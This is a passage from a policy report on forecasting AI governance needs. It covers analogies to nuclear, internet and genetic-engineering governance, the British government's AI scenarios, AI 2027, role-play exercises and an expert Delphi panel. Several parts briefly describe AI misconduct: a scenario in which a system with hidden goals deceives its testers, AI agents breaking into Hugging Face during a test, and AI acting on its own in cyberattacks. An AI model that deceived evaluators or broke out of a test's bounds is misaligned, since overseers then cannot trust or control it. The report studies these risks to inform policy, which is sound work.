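| Hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical things to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

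Some of these entries describe the technology only as it was when people first made rules for it. The "no" for risks from the internet is true of its early days, when, according to Vermeer, its dangers to human safety and national security were largely unforeseen. A forecaster filling in this table in 1980 would have classed the internet as harmless and based policy recommendations on that, and forecasters could make the same mistake with AI.

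Vermeer writes that something like nuclear governance may suit AI if it threatens broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical things that inspectors can monitor. If AI poses minimal risks, governments could fund research and leave most standards to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If AI is both dangerous and easy to develop, he suggests looking to the governance of genetic engineering, and advises caution about anything like the encryption controls.

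The conditions for nuclear-style governance may change before it is in place. The IAEA opened in 1957, eight years after the first Soviet nuclear test, and states did not agree on the non-proliferation treaty until 1968. If a given AI system becomes cheaper to build every year, it could meet those conditions when negotiations start but no longer meet them by the time a treaty applies.

### California's historical cases

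Vermeer treats the early internet mostly as a success, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a missed opportunity. Engineers had designed the network for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. The authorities prosecuted Morris, but the weaknesses he had exposed remained, and they became much harder to fix once the network was commercial.

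Both accounts can be true. Vermeer asked who should set technical standards, while Bommasani and colleagues asked when to build in security. The lesson people draw from an earlier technology depends on the question they ask about it, so "the lesson of the internet" means little unless the question is stated.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested The California Report on Frontier AI Policy in September 2024, the month he vetoed a bill on the safety of the most capable AI models. The report looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. Its main cases were the internet, tobacco and fossil fuels. Tobacco companies had research confirming that smoking was harmful, but spent decades encouraging the public to doubt it. ExxonMobil's scientists projected global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

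Both cases arose because a company knew more than anyone else about the dangers of its product and profited from keeping quiet. At least the first of these conditions also holds for AI developers. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index on which the major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks, and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release. They infer from this a need for public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and outside checks on companies' safety claims.

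Bommasani and colleagues did not claim that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies, and noted that many AI companies publish safety frameworks. Some commenters on the draft thought AI companies were too cooperative for the comparison to be useful. Bommasani and colleagues also pointed out that a state can enforce a building code within its borders but cannot keep software out, and that nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society the way a person can decline to smoke.

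A more serious problem is that tobacco and oil are famous cases because companies concealed the danger. Anyone who studies only such cases is likely to blame the harm on a lack of disclosure. A fairer test would include industries that disclosed their risks and still caused great harm. Even the tobacco case is mixed, since the US Surgeon General publicly linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964 and Americans kept smoking in large numbers for decades. The report concedes that transparency alone is not enough.

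Its short cases on pesticides, building codes and seat belts are more encouraging, though seat belts also show how far policy need and policy demand can diverge. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars from 1968, but 65% of Americans still opposed mandatory seat belt laws in a 1984 poll. Seat belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades. A forecaster in 1960 could have inferred the need for a policy from crash statistics, but not how long the public would resist it.

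California's AI transparency act, which Newsom signed in September 2025, adopted several of the recommendations, including published safety frameworks and whistleblower protections. The historical cases may have helped to persuade legislators, but that would not be evidence of whether AI companies resemble tobacco companies.

### What researchers get from the nuclear analogy

Nuclear technology is the most common analogue in proposals about catastrophic risks from AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that use the analogy to make recommendations and found four problem areas.

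Some of these works study the early years of nuclear technology. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep their fission research secret, with limited or ambiguous success, and Soviet spies later penetrated the Manhattan Project. One researcher concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will preserve their lead, because rivals would be close behind.

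Other works are about rivalry between states. "Chips for Peace", a proposal modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", would have participating states regulate advanced AI, share its benefits widely and restrict the supply of chips to everyone else. In a mathematical model that combines arms races with commercial innovation races, investment in safety sometimes increases risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

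The largest disagreement is over international institutions. Many authors discuss an IAEA for AI, but most doubt that states could copy the agency directly. Newer works on domestic safety rules are more optimistic. For example, a regulator could require an AI developer to show that certain risks are below a fixed threshold, as nuclear regulators do with power stations. It could also make the developer liable for a catastrophe and require it to carry insurance.

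Hatz concludes that the analogy is useful even though AI and nuclear technology differ greatly. Researchers can borrow concepts from it, such as deterrence, to describe rivalry, and can learn from approaches that failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A plan for AI that locks in one country's lead could be rejected for the same reason. The history also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered giving up control of the world's most powerful weapon.

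This verdict is more persuasive for scholars than for forecasters. Hatz included only works that engaged with a nuclear case and drew recommendations from it, so most of the authors in her sample had already decided that the comparison was worth making. She also counts differences as a benefit, because learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is a lesson too, but a researcher could often learn this by studying AI directly. Concepts and bold proposals help a forecaster list possible needs, but they are not evidence that any of those needs will arise.

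### Inspecting uranium and inspecting chips

The most developed use of the nuclear analogy compares international inspection of fissile material with monitoring of AI chips and the data centres that house them. Under the non-proliferation treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors measure it, compare the amounts with the state's records, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody moves it between visits. States might similarly declare large stocks of AI chips and let inspectors check where the chips are and perhaps how they are used.

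| Why inspection works | Fissile material | AI chips and data centres | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders cannot do without the input | A bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium | The largest models need many thousands of advanced chips | Yes, for now |
| Few places produce it | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | A handful of advanced chip factories | Yes |
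| Inspectors can detect it | Radiation and microscopic traces | Buildings, cooling and power use | Partly |
| Dangerous use looks different | Weapons need far higher enrichment than most reactors | The same chips do harmless and dangerous work | No |
| Each new weapon needs more of it | A second bomb needs more material | Anyone with a trained model can copy it | No |
| The main powers want inspection | They came to want it by the late 1960s | They do not agree on the danger | Not yet |

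The chip supply is probably the strongest part of the analogy. Advanced chips come from very few factories, and those factories depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company. A government could hardly build a rival supply chain in secret.

Even the first row may not hold for long. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. These quantities are fairly stable because they depend on physics. By contrast, the computation needed for a given level of AI performance keeps falling as developers find more efficient methods. Bommasani and colleagues cite R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as an example. They add that developers increasingly use computation when a model answers questions, as well as during training. An agency that watched only for giant training runs would gradually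 miss more of the important developments in AI.

Chips give off no radiation, so a hidden store of them is harder to find than a hidden store of uranium. Large data centres are easier to find because they need so much electricity and cooling, but it is harder to verify what they are being used for. Uranium for most power reactors is below 5% uranium-235, while weapons material is usually around 90%, so an inspector can learn a good deal about the material's purpose by measuring it. But a chip that is training a medical model looks the same as one that is training a model to attack computers. To tell them apart, inspectors would need information about the computation, which companies regard as a trade secret and states may regard as a military secret.

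The analogy fails most clearly once a model exists. Its weights, the numbers that a developer sets during training, fit on ordinary storage devices. Unlike someone who steals a bomb, someone who steals the weights can make as many copies as there are machines to run them. Running many copies still takes many chips, so monitoring chips could limit the scale of misuse, but it could not recover the model.

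According to Hatz, Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear arms control, argues that checking an AI treaty could become no harder than the problems states have already managed with nuclear weapons, provided that inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments develop the methods in advance. Nuclear inspection methods took decades to develop. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the IAEA did not adopt its stronger model agreement until 1997.

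The comparison therefore supports a narrower forecast than "the world will need an IAEA for AI". Governments will probably need to know who controls very large concentrations of advanced chips, and preparing to find out will take years. They will need other ways to protect model weights and to judge what a model can do.

### Asilomar's answer to the same question

Someone who starts with genetic engineering would give a quite different answer about how to oversee dangerous AI research. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that modified microbes might escape and cause cancer. Leading researchers stopped the experiments that worried them, and a committee of scientists asked colleagues everywhere to do the same. Vermeer cites Paul Berg, one of those researchers, as saying that every academic and industrial laboratory complied. In 1975 about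 140 people, including scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the research could resume with restrictions, and American guidelines followed.

Scientists working with recombinant DNA matched containment to the risk of each experiment, so more dangerous work required better-sealed laboratories or microbes too weak to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health, rather than an international agency, enforced the guidelines by making them a condition of its grants, which most of the researchers depended on. Applied to AI, this model would mean rules for containing dangerous tests and a way to enforce them. Private AI companies do not depend on public grants, so the pressure to comply would have to come from law, insurers or customers.

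Vermeer attributes the success to a small community of researchers who agreed that the risks were real and kept to technical questions of safety. These conditions no longer held when scientists became able to edit the genes of human embryos with CRISPR, a cheaper and more precise technique. Many more people had an interest in the outcome, and they disagreed about ethics as well as safety. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies with edited genomes. Other researchers had known of his work but had not stopped him. A 2023 call for a pause in AI development also failed, and Vermeer observes that even many of its signatories ignored it.

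This history casts some doubt on Vermeer's advice to look to genetic engineering if AI becomes dangerous and easy to develop. The Asilomar guidelines worked among a few specialists. If dangerous AI were easy to build, many more people would have to agree, as with CRISPR. Shared norms and chip inspections both work best when development is concentrated in a few places.

Norms among scientists also do little to restrain a government that cheats. Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and joined the consensus while their government was building a secret biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. Intrusive inspection would at least have had some chance of finding it.

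Genetic engineering shows that research can be dangerous before anyone releases a product, a lesson that the nuclear comparison tends to obscure. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues argued for oversight of AI companies' internal testing, noting that biosecurity rules cover laboratory work whether or not it leads to a release. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. One success doesn't show that analogies are a reliable way to forecast policy needs, but this one did identify a gap that the EU AI Act largely leaves open.

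### Testing whether analogies improve forecasts

Few researchers have tested whether reasoning from analogues makes forecasts more accurate. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) tested this by asking experts to predict the decisions that parties would make in eight conflicts. Some experts used unaided judgement. Others listed as many similar conflicts as they could, rated how closely each resembled the target conflict, and matched each one's outcome to one of the target's possible outcomes. An administrator, not the expert, then derived the forecast from these answers.

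| Method | Accurate forecasts |
|---|---|
| Unaided experts | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, experts with at least two analogues and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Unaided experts forecast little better than chance. Using structured analogies reduced errors by about a fifth, but most forecasts were still wrong. Letting experts collaborate did not help.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. A companion study, Green and Armstrong's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2004), compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices. A press release about that research, INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, reports that 68 high-confidence forecasts were 28% accurate, while 35 low-confidence forecasts were 41% accurate. Random guesses would also have been right 28% of the time, according to innovations-report's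 copy of the release.

These results support listing several analogues, but they transfer only partly to AI policy. Each conflict had a short list of possible decisions, and the researchers knew which one had occurred. Nobody has such a list for the institutions that a society might need in 2035. The 60% figure also comes from experts who could recall two similar conflicts, while very few people have helped to govern even one technology comparable to AI. The figure is hard to interpret because those experts may have been better forecasters to begin with, or their conflicts may have been easier to predict.

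### How analogies mislead

The easiest mistake is to choose a past technology for comparison because it supports a conclusion already reached. Someone who wants strict control of AI can cite nuclear weapons, and an opponent can cite the internet, without either saying anything false. One remedy is to write down the selection criteria first and then ask people who disagree with one another to nominate cases.

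This precaution isn't always enough. Green and Armstrong later applied their method to what they called "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming", and asked experts with different viewpoints for analogues. *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, found the general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed". The description of the target looks like a problem, because people who search for cases resembling an alarm will mostly find other alarms and miss dangers that scientists identified correctly and governments then dealt with quietly. A forecaster should describe AI by its features, such as who can build it and who bears the harm, and avoid words like "alarm" and "revolution" when searching for analogues.

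Memory also distorts the choice of earlier technologies to compare with AI, because people recall catastrophes and triumphs far more readily than technologies that existing law handled without difficulty. Psychologists have found that novices tend to remember cases that resemble a problem on the surface before cases with the same underlying structure. Hatz's review includes warnings that there has been only one nuclear age, and that nobody can rerun it to see what would have happened otherwise.

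Researchers could get a better sample by choosing technologies with a rule that ignores fame. For example, they could take every technology for which someone in Congress proposed a new regulator between 1950 and 2000, then count how many got one and how many turned out to need one. This would take months, and people would disagree about which technologies needed a regulator, but it would give a starting probability that forecasters could adjust for AI's particular features. The same list would help check earlier predictions about computers, automation and nanotechnology.

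Metaphors cause a different kind of error, because they can imply a legal category. Hatz, citing a 2023 review of AI metaphors by Matthijs Maas, mentions comparisons with fire, the human brain, climate change and first contact with aliens. Most of these have no legal consequences, but some metaphors do. The US government classed encryption as a munition, so exporters needed its permission to sell ordinary software. After lawyers described the same code as speech, constitutional protection weakened the export controls.

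Model weights could also be classified in several ways. Exporting them might require a licence if they are munitions, free speech law might protect them if they are publications, and their maker might be liable for defects if they are products. A drafter can guard against letting the label decide the policy by trying each classification and noting which duties it adds or removes. If the duties depend on the label, legislators should debate them directly and choose the label afterwards.

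## Scenarios and simulation exercises

Earlier technologies offer little guidance on situations that none of them created, such as an economy in which software can do most office work. Governments often explore such situations by writing scenarios. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, normally without a probability. For each scenario, an analyst asks which rules, powers or public bodies the government would wish it had prepared.

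The Government Office for Science, which supports the British government's chief scientific adviser, has produced two of the most detailed public sets of scenarios. Officials wrote the first, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit, but did not publish it until April 2025. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced it in June 2026.

### How 32 futures became five

The 2023 team began by looking for critical uncertainties, factors that matter greatly to the future of AI but that nobody can predict well. With the help of more than 70 experts, it settled on five: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. The team described two plausible extremes for each factor in 2030, which gives 32 possible combinations.

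To shorten the list, the team used morphological analysis, in which analysts compare outcomes in pairs and discard every combination that contains an incompatible pair. Ruling out one pair removes eight of the 32 futures, because the other three factors can combine in eight ways. Thirteen futures remained, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The team then wrote a narrative for each of the five.

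The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used the same method with more factors in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. Its researchers narrowed 25 factors to nine and treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. They rejected futures in which the United States and China race for AI supremacy before AI can greatly speed up AI research, because they thought neither government would treat AI as a security priority until then. That assumption is debatable, since a government might start racing in anticipation of such AI. Morphological analysis makes such assumptions visible, but it can't show that they are right.

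CFG also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, exist without large-scale misuse. It did so because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted a manageable number of scenarios, not because it considered these futures unlikely. A minister who used this set to decide whether to restrict open-weight models would see powerful ones only in futures where people misuse them on a large scale. Anyone using a set of scenarios should find out whether a future was left out because it could not happen or because it seemed less relevant.

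### The 2026 scenarios

The 2026 edition treats job losses as a separate factor, which makes six, and scores each from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
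| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, AI progress slows and AI mostly assists workers. In Open Frontier, progress also slows, but open-weight models are nearly as good as the best models, so criminals and hostile states can use capable AI as easily as businesses can. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved in most tasks and allied countries agree on safety standards. In Transformation Economy, AI has the same abilities, but two American companies dominate the market and unemployment reaches recession levels. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost all mental work, and the leading system has hidden goals it acquired by accident in training.

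The scores cover only the range that the Government Office for Science considers plausible, so even a capability score of 1 can describe capable AI. In Slow Burn, for example, AI writes nearly all code by 2030. The five narratives are a small sample of the 15,625 possible combinations of six factors with five possible scores each. The office expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios.

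### Why the scenarios have no probabilities

The Government Office for Science does not assign probabilities to its scenarios. It regards the future of AI as deeply uncertain, meaning that people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the possible outcomes. CFG considered adding probabilities but decided against it because it wanted readers to think about every scenario, not only the most likely ones. A scenario with several uncertain parts has only a small chance of coming true in full. Readers who saw such a low probability might ignore the scenario, even though a given policy may depend on only one or two of its features.

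The drawback is that officials still have to judge which futures are likelier when they divide a budget, and others cannot check those judgements unless they are written down. The Government Office for Science does judge likelihood elsewhere in the same document. For example, it expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated, which makes the broad competition in the Open Frontier scenario less likely.

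Critics often say that participants in scenario work choose futures they already find familiar, and leaving out probabilities makes this easier because nobody has to defend the choice. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it assumed AI would be highly capable and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It considered these the most relevant for testing its policies, and they probably put the most strain on a health service. But a hospital plan that relies on AI to save doctors' time also needs testing in Slow Burn, where public opposition discourages some uses of AI in healthcare.

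### Why the British government does nothing in them

Both editions leave out any intervention by the UK government. If a scenario already contained a British licensing system for AI, officials could not use it to find out what difference licensing would make. The 2023 team called its scenarios "policy off", and the Government Office for Science conceded that it was implausible that the government would do nothing until 2030.

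This choice affected which futures the team wrote. Most of the experts it consulted thought that governments would have to intervene to control the risks, so the team left out any future that was largely benign without intervention. A set of troubled futures can show where a policy fails, but hardly that a policy is unnecessary. The 2026 team added the Augmented Growth scenario partly to give a more balanced picture.

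Other governments act in the scenarios, and only Britain is supposed not to. In Take-Off, for example, the leading American companies have merged into a partnership with the US government. Augmented Growth appears to break the rule about Britain, because allies including the Five Eyes intelligence partners, of which Britain is one, have set shared safety standards. This makes the scenario hard to use for testing whether Britain should join such an agreement, since it has apparently joined already.

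### What changed in three years

An annex to the 2026 edition compares the new scenarios with the old ones.

| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | AI still spreads and finds new uses when progress slows |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1, and open models bring more benefits |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5 |
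| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety falls from 4 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | Augmented Growth takes its place |

The change to adoption corrected a weakness in the original. The 2023 scenario about mass automation had only a middling score for adoption, even though companies cannot replace workers on a large scale with AI they do not use. This inconsistency had passed both the coherence checks and the expert vote.

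Scores from the two editions are not directly comparable because the whole scale has moved. AI Disappoints described AI in 2030 as only somewhat better than AI in the early 2020s. Real systems had surpassed that level by 2026, so the lowest score now represents much more capable AI.

The scale may soon need revising again. In the slow trajectory, AI systems in 2030 complete software tasks that take an experienced person days. The Government Office for Science also cites METR's estimates that the time horizon was about 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles about every seven months. In Slow Burn, progress slows only after 2028. If the time horizon kept doubling at METR's estimated rate until the start of 2028, it would already be nearly three working weeks. The comparison is imperfect because METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems complete 50% of the time, but Slow Burn leaves little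 room for progress before the slowdown. A department that plans with scenarios needs to check the scenarios' starting assumptions at least once a year.

### A stress test of a safety rule

A stress test checks how a proposed policy would perform in each of several scenarios. The Government Office for Science advises officials to ask which features of each future would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to change now. It also recommends backcasting, which means choosing a desirable future and working backwards to the steps that lead there. Officials are also advised to test plans against sudden shocks. In one suggested shock, safety checks agreed with AI companies fail because nobody can test a general system in every use.

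The following stress test is an illustration and does not come from the Government Office for Science. In it, Parliament places safety duties on any company that trains a model above a compute threshold, an amount of training computation that only a few companies can afford. Each company must test its model for dangerous abilities before releasing it in Britain, protect the model's weights from theft and report serious incidents.

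| Scenario | Where the rule fails | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | It covers the main developers, but much of the harm comes from fake media and from agents that other companies run | Duties on companies that use AI agents in sensitive work |
| Open Frontier | Many developers are abroad, and users can strip the safeguards from downloaded models | Duties on companies that adapt or host models, and better cyber defences |
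| Augmented Growth | It mostly works, but nobody can confirm that every country enforces the shared standards | Inspection rights under the international agreement |
| Transformation Economy | Both leading companies comply, but the main harm is unemployment | Separate policies on tax, income support and retraining |
| Take-Off | The dangerous system is at work in the United States months before its public release, and it deceives its testers | Duties that cover internal use, and an agreement giving British evaluators early access |

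The rule assumes that a few companies control the most dangerous AI. That assumption is false in the Open Frontier scenario, and changing the threshold would not fix the rule, because a low threshold would catch thousands of harmless developers and still miss people who modify a model at home. The assumption holds better in Transformation Economy than in any other scenario, but the rule does not address the largest problem there. Britain would also depend heavily on the two companies it was regulating, so they might force it to weaken the rule by threatening to withdraw their products.

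Take-Off is the most worrying scenario because the rule might do harm there. If officials trust a test that the system can deceive, they may allow the system into hospitals and power stations they would otherwise have protected. An Act of Parliament could not give British evaluators the right to examine a system inside an American public-private partnership. Ministers would have to negotiate that access, and they would have more bargaining power before the system existed. They would also need a way to disconnect AI from essential services, which they could prepare without anyone's permission.

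Duties on the companies that use AI are a good candidate to add to the original rule, because they would help in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, and probably in any future where agents run important services. The original rule works reasonably well in one of the five scenarios, but this does not mean it has a 20% chance of success. The scenarios have no assigned probabilities, and counting them treats each as equally likely. A drafter could also adjust a rule until it worked in all five scenarios and still see it fail in a future that none of them describes.

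### AI 2027, a single story with dates

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes one scenario in detail. In the story, the fictional American company OpenBrain automates its own research, Chinese spies steal the weights of one of its models in early 2027, and an AI system that programs better than any human arrives that March. Superintelligence follows within months. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the company slows down.

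Dates make such a story checkable. Almost nothing that happens can prove the five British scenarios wrong if the real future will contain elements of all of them. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, in March 2028. This extrapolation is crude, because in the story AI itself accelerates the research.

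The grading covers only the scenario's opening months, which are a fairly ordinary continuation of existing trends. It provides little evidence about the events that would create the largest policy needs, such as the theft of the weights or the government's reaction to superintelligence. With a one-year delay, model weights would still need protection, but a government would have another year to prepare, which matters a great deal if better security takes three years to build.

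Vivid detail can make a story seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The group asked about a suspension alone gave an average probability of 0.14%, while the group asked about both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension gave 0.47%. The second event cannot be more probable than the first, because it includes the first and adds a condition, but the invasion gave forecasters a reason for the suspension and so made it easier to believe.

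*AI 2027* contains hundreds of such conditions. Several of its authors expected the main events to come later than in the story, but a reader is more likely to remember the spies and the dates than that qualification. Writing several scenarios offers some protection, since a reader can hardly believe all of them, but one of the five may still be much more gripping than the others. When the 2023 team tested its scenarios on members of the public, participants found risks easier to imagine than opportunities, and the same is probably true of officials.

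### Role-play exercises

The people in a written scenario do what its author decides. In a role-play exercise, participants take the parts of companies, ministers or states and respond to one another, so the outcome can surprise its designers. This makes role-play useful for exploring how people will use AI, which is the second question in the chain from capability to remedy.

Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox described a game of this kind in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020), after more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants each. Players lead governments and AI companies, and decide which technologies to develop, how much to invest in safety, and whether to cooperate with rivals. Facilitators determine the results. In a 2024 paper, the game's facilitators reviewed 43 sessions of a later version, *Intelligence Rising*. Races between developers repeatedly made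 the situation less stable. Players often reached international agreements, but these proved fragile, and cyber theft could wipe out the front-runner's advantage. These results suggest a need for ways to verify agreements and protect model weights.

These findings come from the facilitators' observations, and the game's design explains some of them. If the rules let players build very powerful AI within a few turns and reward whoever builds it first, players will race. The game can show how people behave under those incentives, but not whether the real incentives are the same.

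In one of RAND's 2025 crisis exercises, participants acted as senior members of the US National Security Council while AI-driven cyberattacks damaged American infrastructure. They did not know whether a foreign state, a terrorist group or an AI system acting on its own was responsible, and the right response depended on which it was. For example, the threats a government might make against a state would be no use against software. RAND concluded that the United States needs faster technical analysis of such attacks, infrastructure that can withstand them, and communication channels set up in advance. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raised the same question of responsibility on a much smaller scale.

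### The Canadian workshop

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a full day. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted the event with the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister. Participants discussed prepared scenarios, partly in breakout groups, so the event was closer to a stress test than to a game. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the scenarios and the policies that came out of it.

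The organisers chose five scenarios from the 30 possible combinations of five speeds of AI progress, two levels of human control and three numbers of leading developers. In one, progress stalls. In another, AI advances quickly but remains below human level in some important abilities. The other three involve artificial superintelligence (ASI) controlled by several rivals, by a single actor or by nobody.

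Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort the resulting policies into "no regrets" measures, which would help in most of the scenarios, and "necessary bets", which would matter mainly in one. The no-regrets measures include monitoring of AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers, limits on AI in important military decisions, and stores of essential information in case the internet has to be shut down. The necessary bets include emergency plans for stopping an uncontrolled ASI and an international power to prevent anyone from creating ASI until there is enough evidence that people can control it.

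A cautious government would normally carry out the no-regrets measures and only prepare the bets. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that it may have to implement both as soon as possible, because a sudden advance in AI might leave no time later, and they consider the costs relatively modest. But the bets are hard to combine. The bet for a stall in progress is to speed up AI adoption by removing regulatory obstacles, while one bet for fast progress is an international limit on how much of society AI may automate. A government can prepare for both futures but can't fully carry out both policies, so it has to judge which future is more likely.

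Their main conclusion, that governments must prepare for superintelligence within five years, also partly reflects the choice of scenarios. The organisers favoured extreme futures because they considered them the most neglected. This is a sensible way to discover needs that officials have overlooked, but it provides no evidence about how likely those needs are to arise. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue separately that even a 5% chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plan. That argument depends on a probability that did not come from the exercise.

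### Whether exercises improve decisions

The best evidence for role-play concerns predicting what people will do. Kesten Green (2002) gave several groups descriptions of six real conflicts and asked them to forecast the decisions that followed. People using unaided judgement were right 28% of the time, and game theorists 37%. Students who acted out the conflicts reached the real decision 64% of the time. Acting out a dispute seems to reveal pressures that are hard to work out alone. The result applies only partly to AI policy, for the same reasons that Green's later work on analogies does.

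There is less evidence for written scenarios. Paul Schoemaker (1993) found that management students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working through several scenarios, which is usually an improvement because most people's ranges are too narrow. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) found in another experiment that scenario planning made students less sensitive to how a choice was worded. None of these studies shows that using scenarios helps a ministry produce better laws.

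Governments mostly report how much they use scenarios. The Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used its 2023 scenarios and that they are in regular demand. Officials may find them useful, but demand is not evidence that the scenarios improved any policy, and the office does not name a decision that a department changed because of them.

Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026 did not address security or military matters, according to *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* (2026), a collection of short expert comments from the Network for Strategic Analysis. Contributor Balkan Devlen noted that the Privy Council Office, the prime minister's own department, had co-hosted the workshop on those risks fifteen months earlier. The exercise had no visible effect on the country's main AI policy, but this is a single case,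 and the government may have been saving the subject for its forthcoming national security strategy, where Devlen hoped to see it.

Britain's preparations for a pandemic failed in a similar way. In October 2016 the government rehearsed a severe influenza outbreak in Exercise Cygnus, which revealed serious weaknesses, including in social care. By June 2020, months into the Covid-19 pandemic, it had completed only 8 of the exercise's 22 recommendations. The later public inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic because planners had concentrated on influenza, the disease they knew best. The exercise correctly identified several policy needs, but the government had not considered enough different scenarios or ensured that the recommendations were carried out.

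A government could test fairly cheaply whether its AI exercises improve its plans. Officials would write down what they planned to do and which events would change their minds, once before an exercise and again afterwards. Reviewers would judge both versions without knowing which came first. A year later, an auditor would check how many of the new measures had a budget and a named official responsible for them.

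## Surveys, expert panels and probability forecasts

Scenarios usually don't include probabilities, so officials who have to divide a budget often consult experts as well. They can ask a small panel which policies it wants and which it expects, poll several hundred people about what the world will be like in ten years, or collect numerical probabilities and score them against what happens.

### A panel on European AI rules

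In a Delphi survey, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds they see how the group answered and can revise their own views, which usually brings them closer to consensus. A Policy Delphi is instead designed to bring out disagreements about policy options and the reasons for them.

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used a Policy Delphi to study European AI governance. In April 2024 they invited 203 experts from EU institutions, universities, think tanks and industry. The first round drew 22 responses and the second 19, from 29 people in all. Most questions used a five-point scale, such as "very unlikely" to "very likely". Ojanen and colleagues measured consensus by the combined share of responses for the two most popular neighbouring answers. They called a share above 80% high consensus, above 70% medium and above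 60% low.

These consensus labels can mislead. If answers were spread evenly over the five-point scale, any two neighbouring answers would add up to 40%. In a group of 19, only four people separate a low consensus from a high one. One of the two answers may also be "neutral". Ojanen and colleagues report a high consensus, 82%, that severe safety restrictions on larger AI models in the next few years were "neutral to unlikely", but only half of those people had called the restrictions unlikely. The rest had chosen "neutral".

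In the second round, the panel rated how important six things are for keeping the EU AI Act up to date as AI changes. Resources for the authorities that enforce the Act came first, averaging 4.44 out of 5, and 67% of the panel called them very important. The power to amend details of the Act without passing a new one averaged 3.94. A definition of AI that names no particular technology averaged only 3.61, although EU lawmakers rely heavily on such definitions to make laws last. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision before they comply fully with the law, came last at 3.39. Ojanen and colleagues conclude that a law's durability depends more on enforcement than on its technical details or scope.

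In this report's terms, the panel was more worried about institutional gaps than regulatory ones. The timing may partly explain this. EU governments gave the Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, a week before the second round opened, which settled its scope but left its enforcement open. Experts might have worried more about regulatory gaps in 2021, when the draft Act had no rules on general-purpose models for inspectors to enforce.

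The panel also rated several statements twice, once for how desirable they were and once for how probable.

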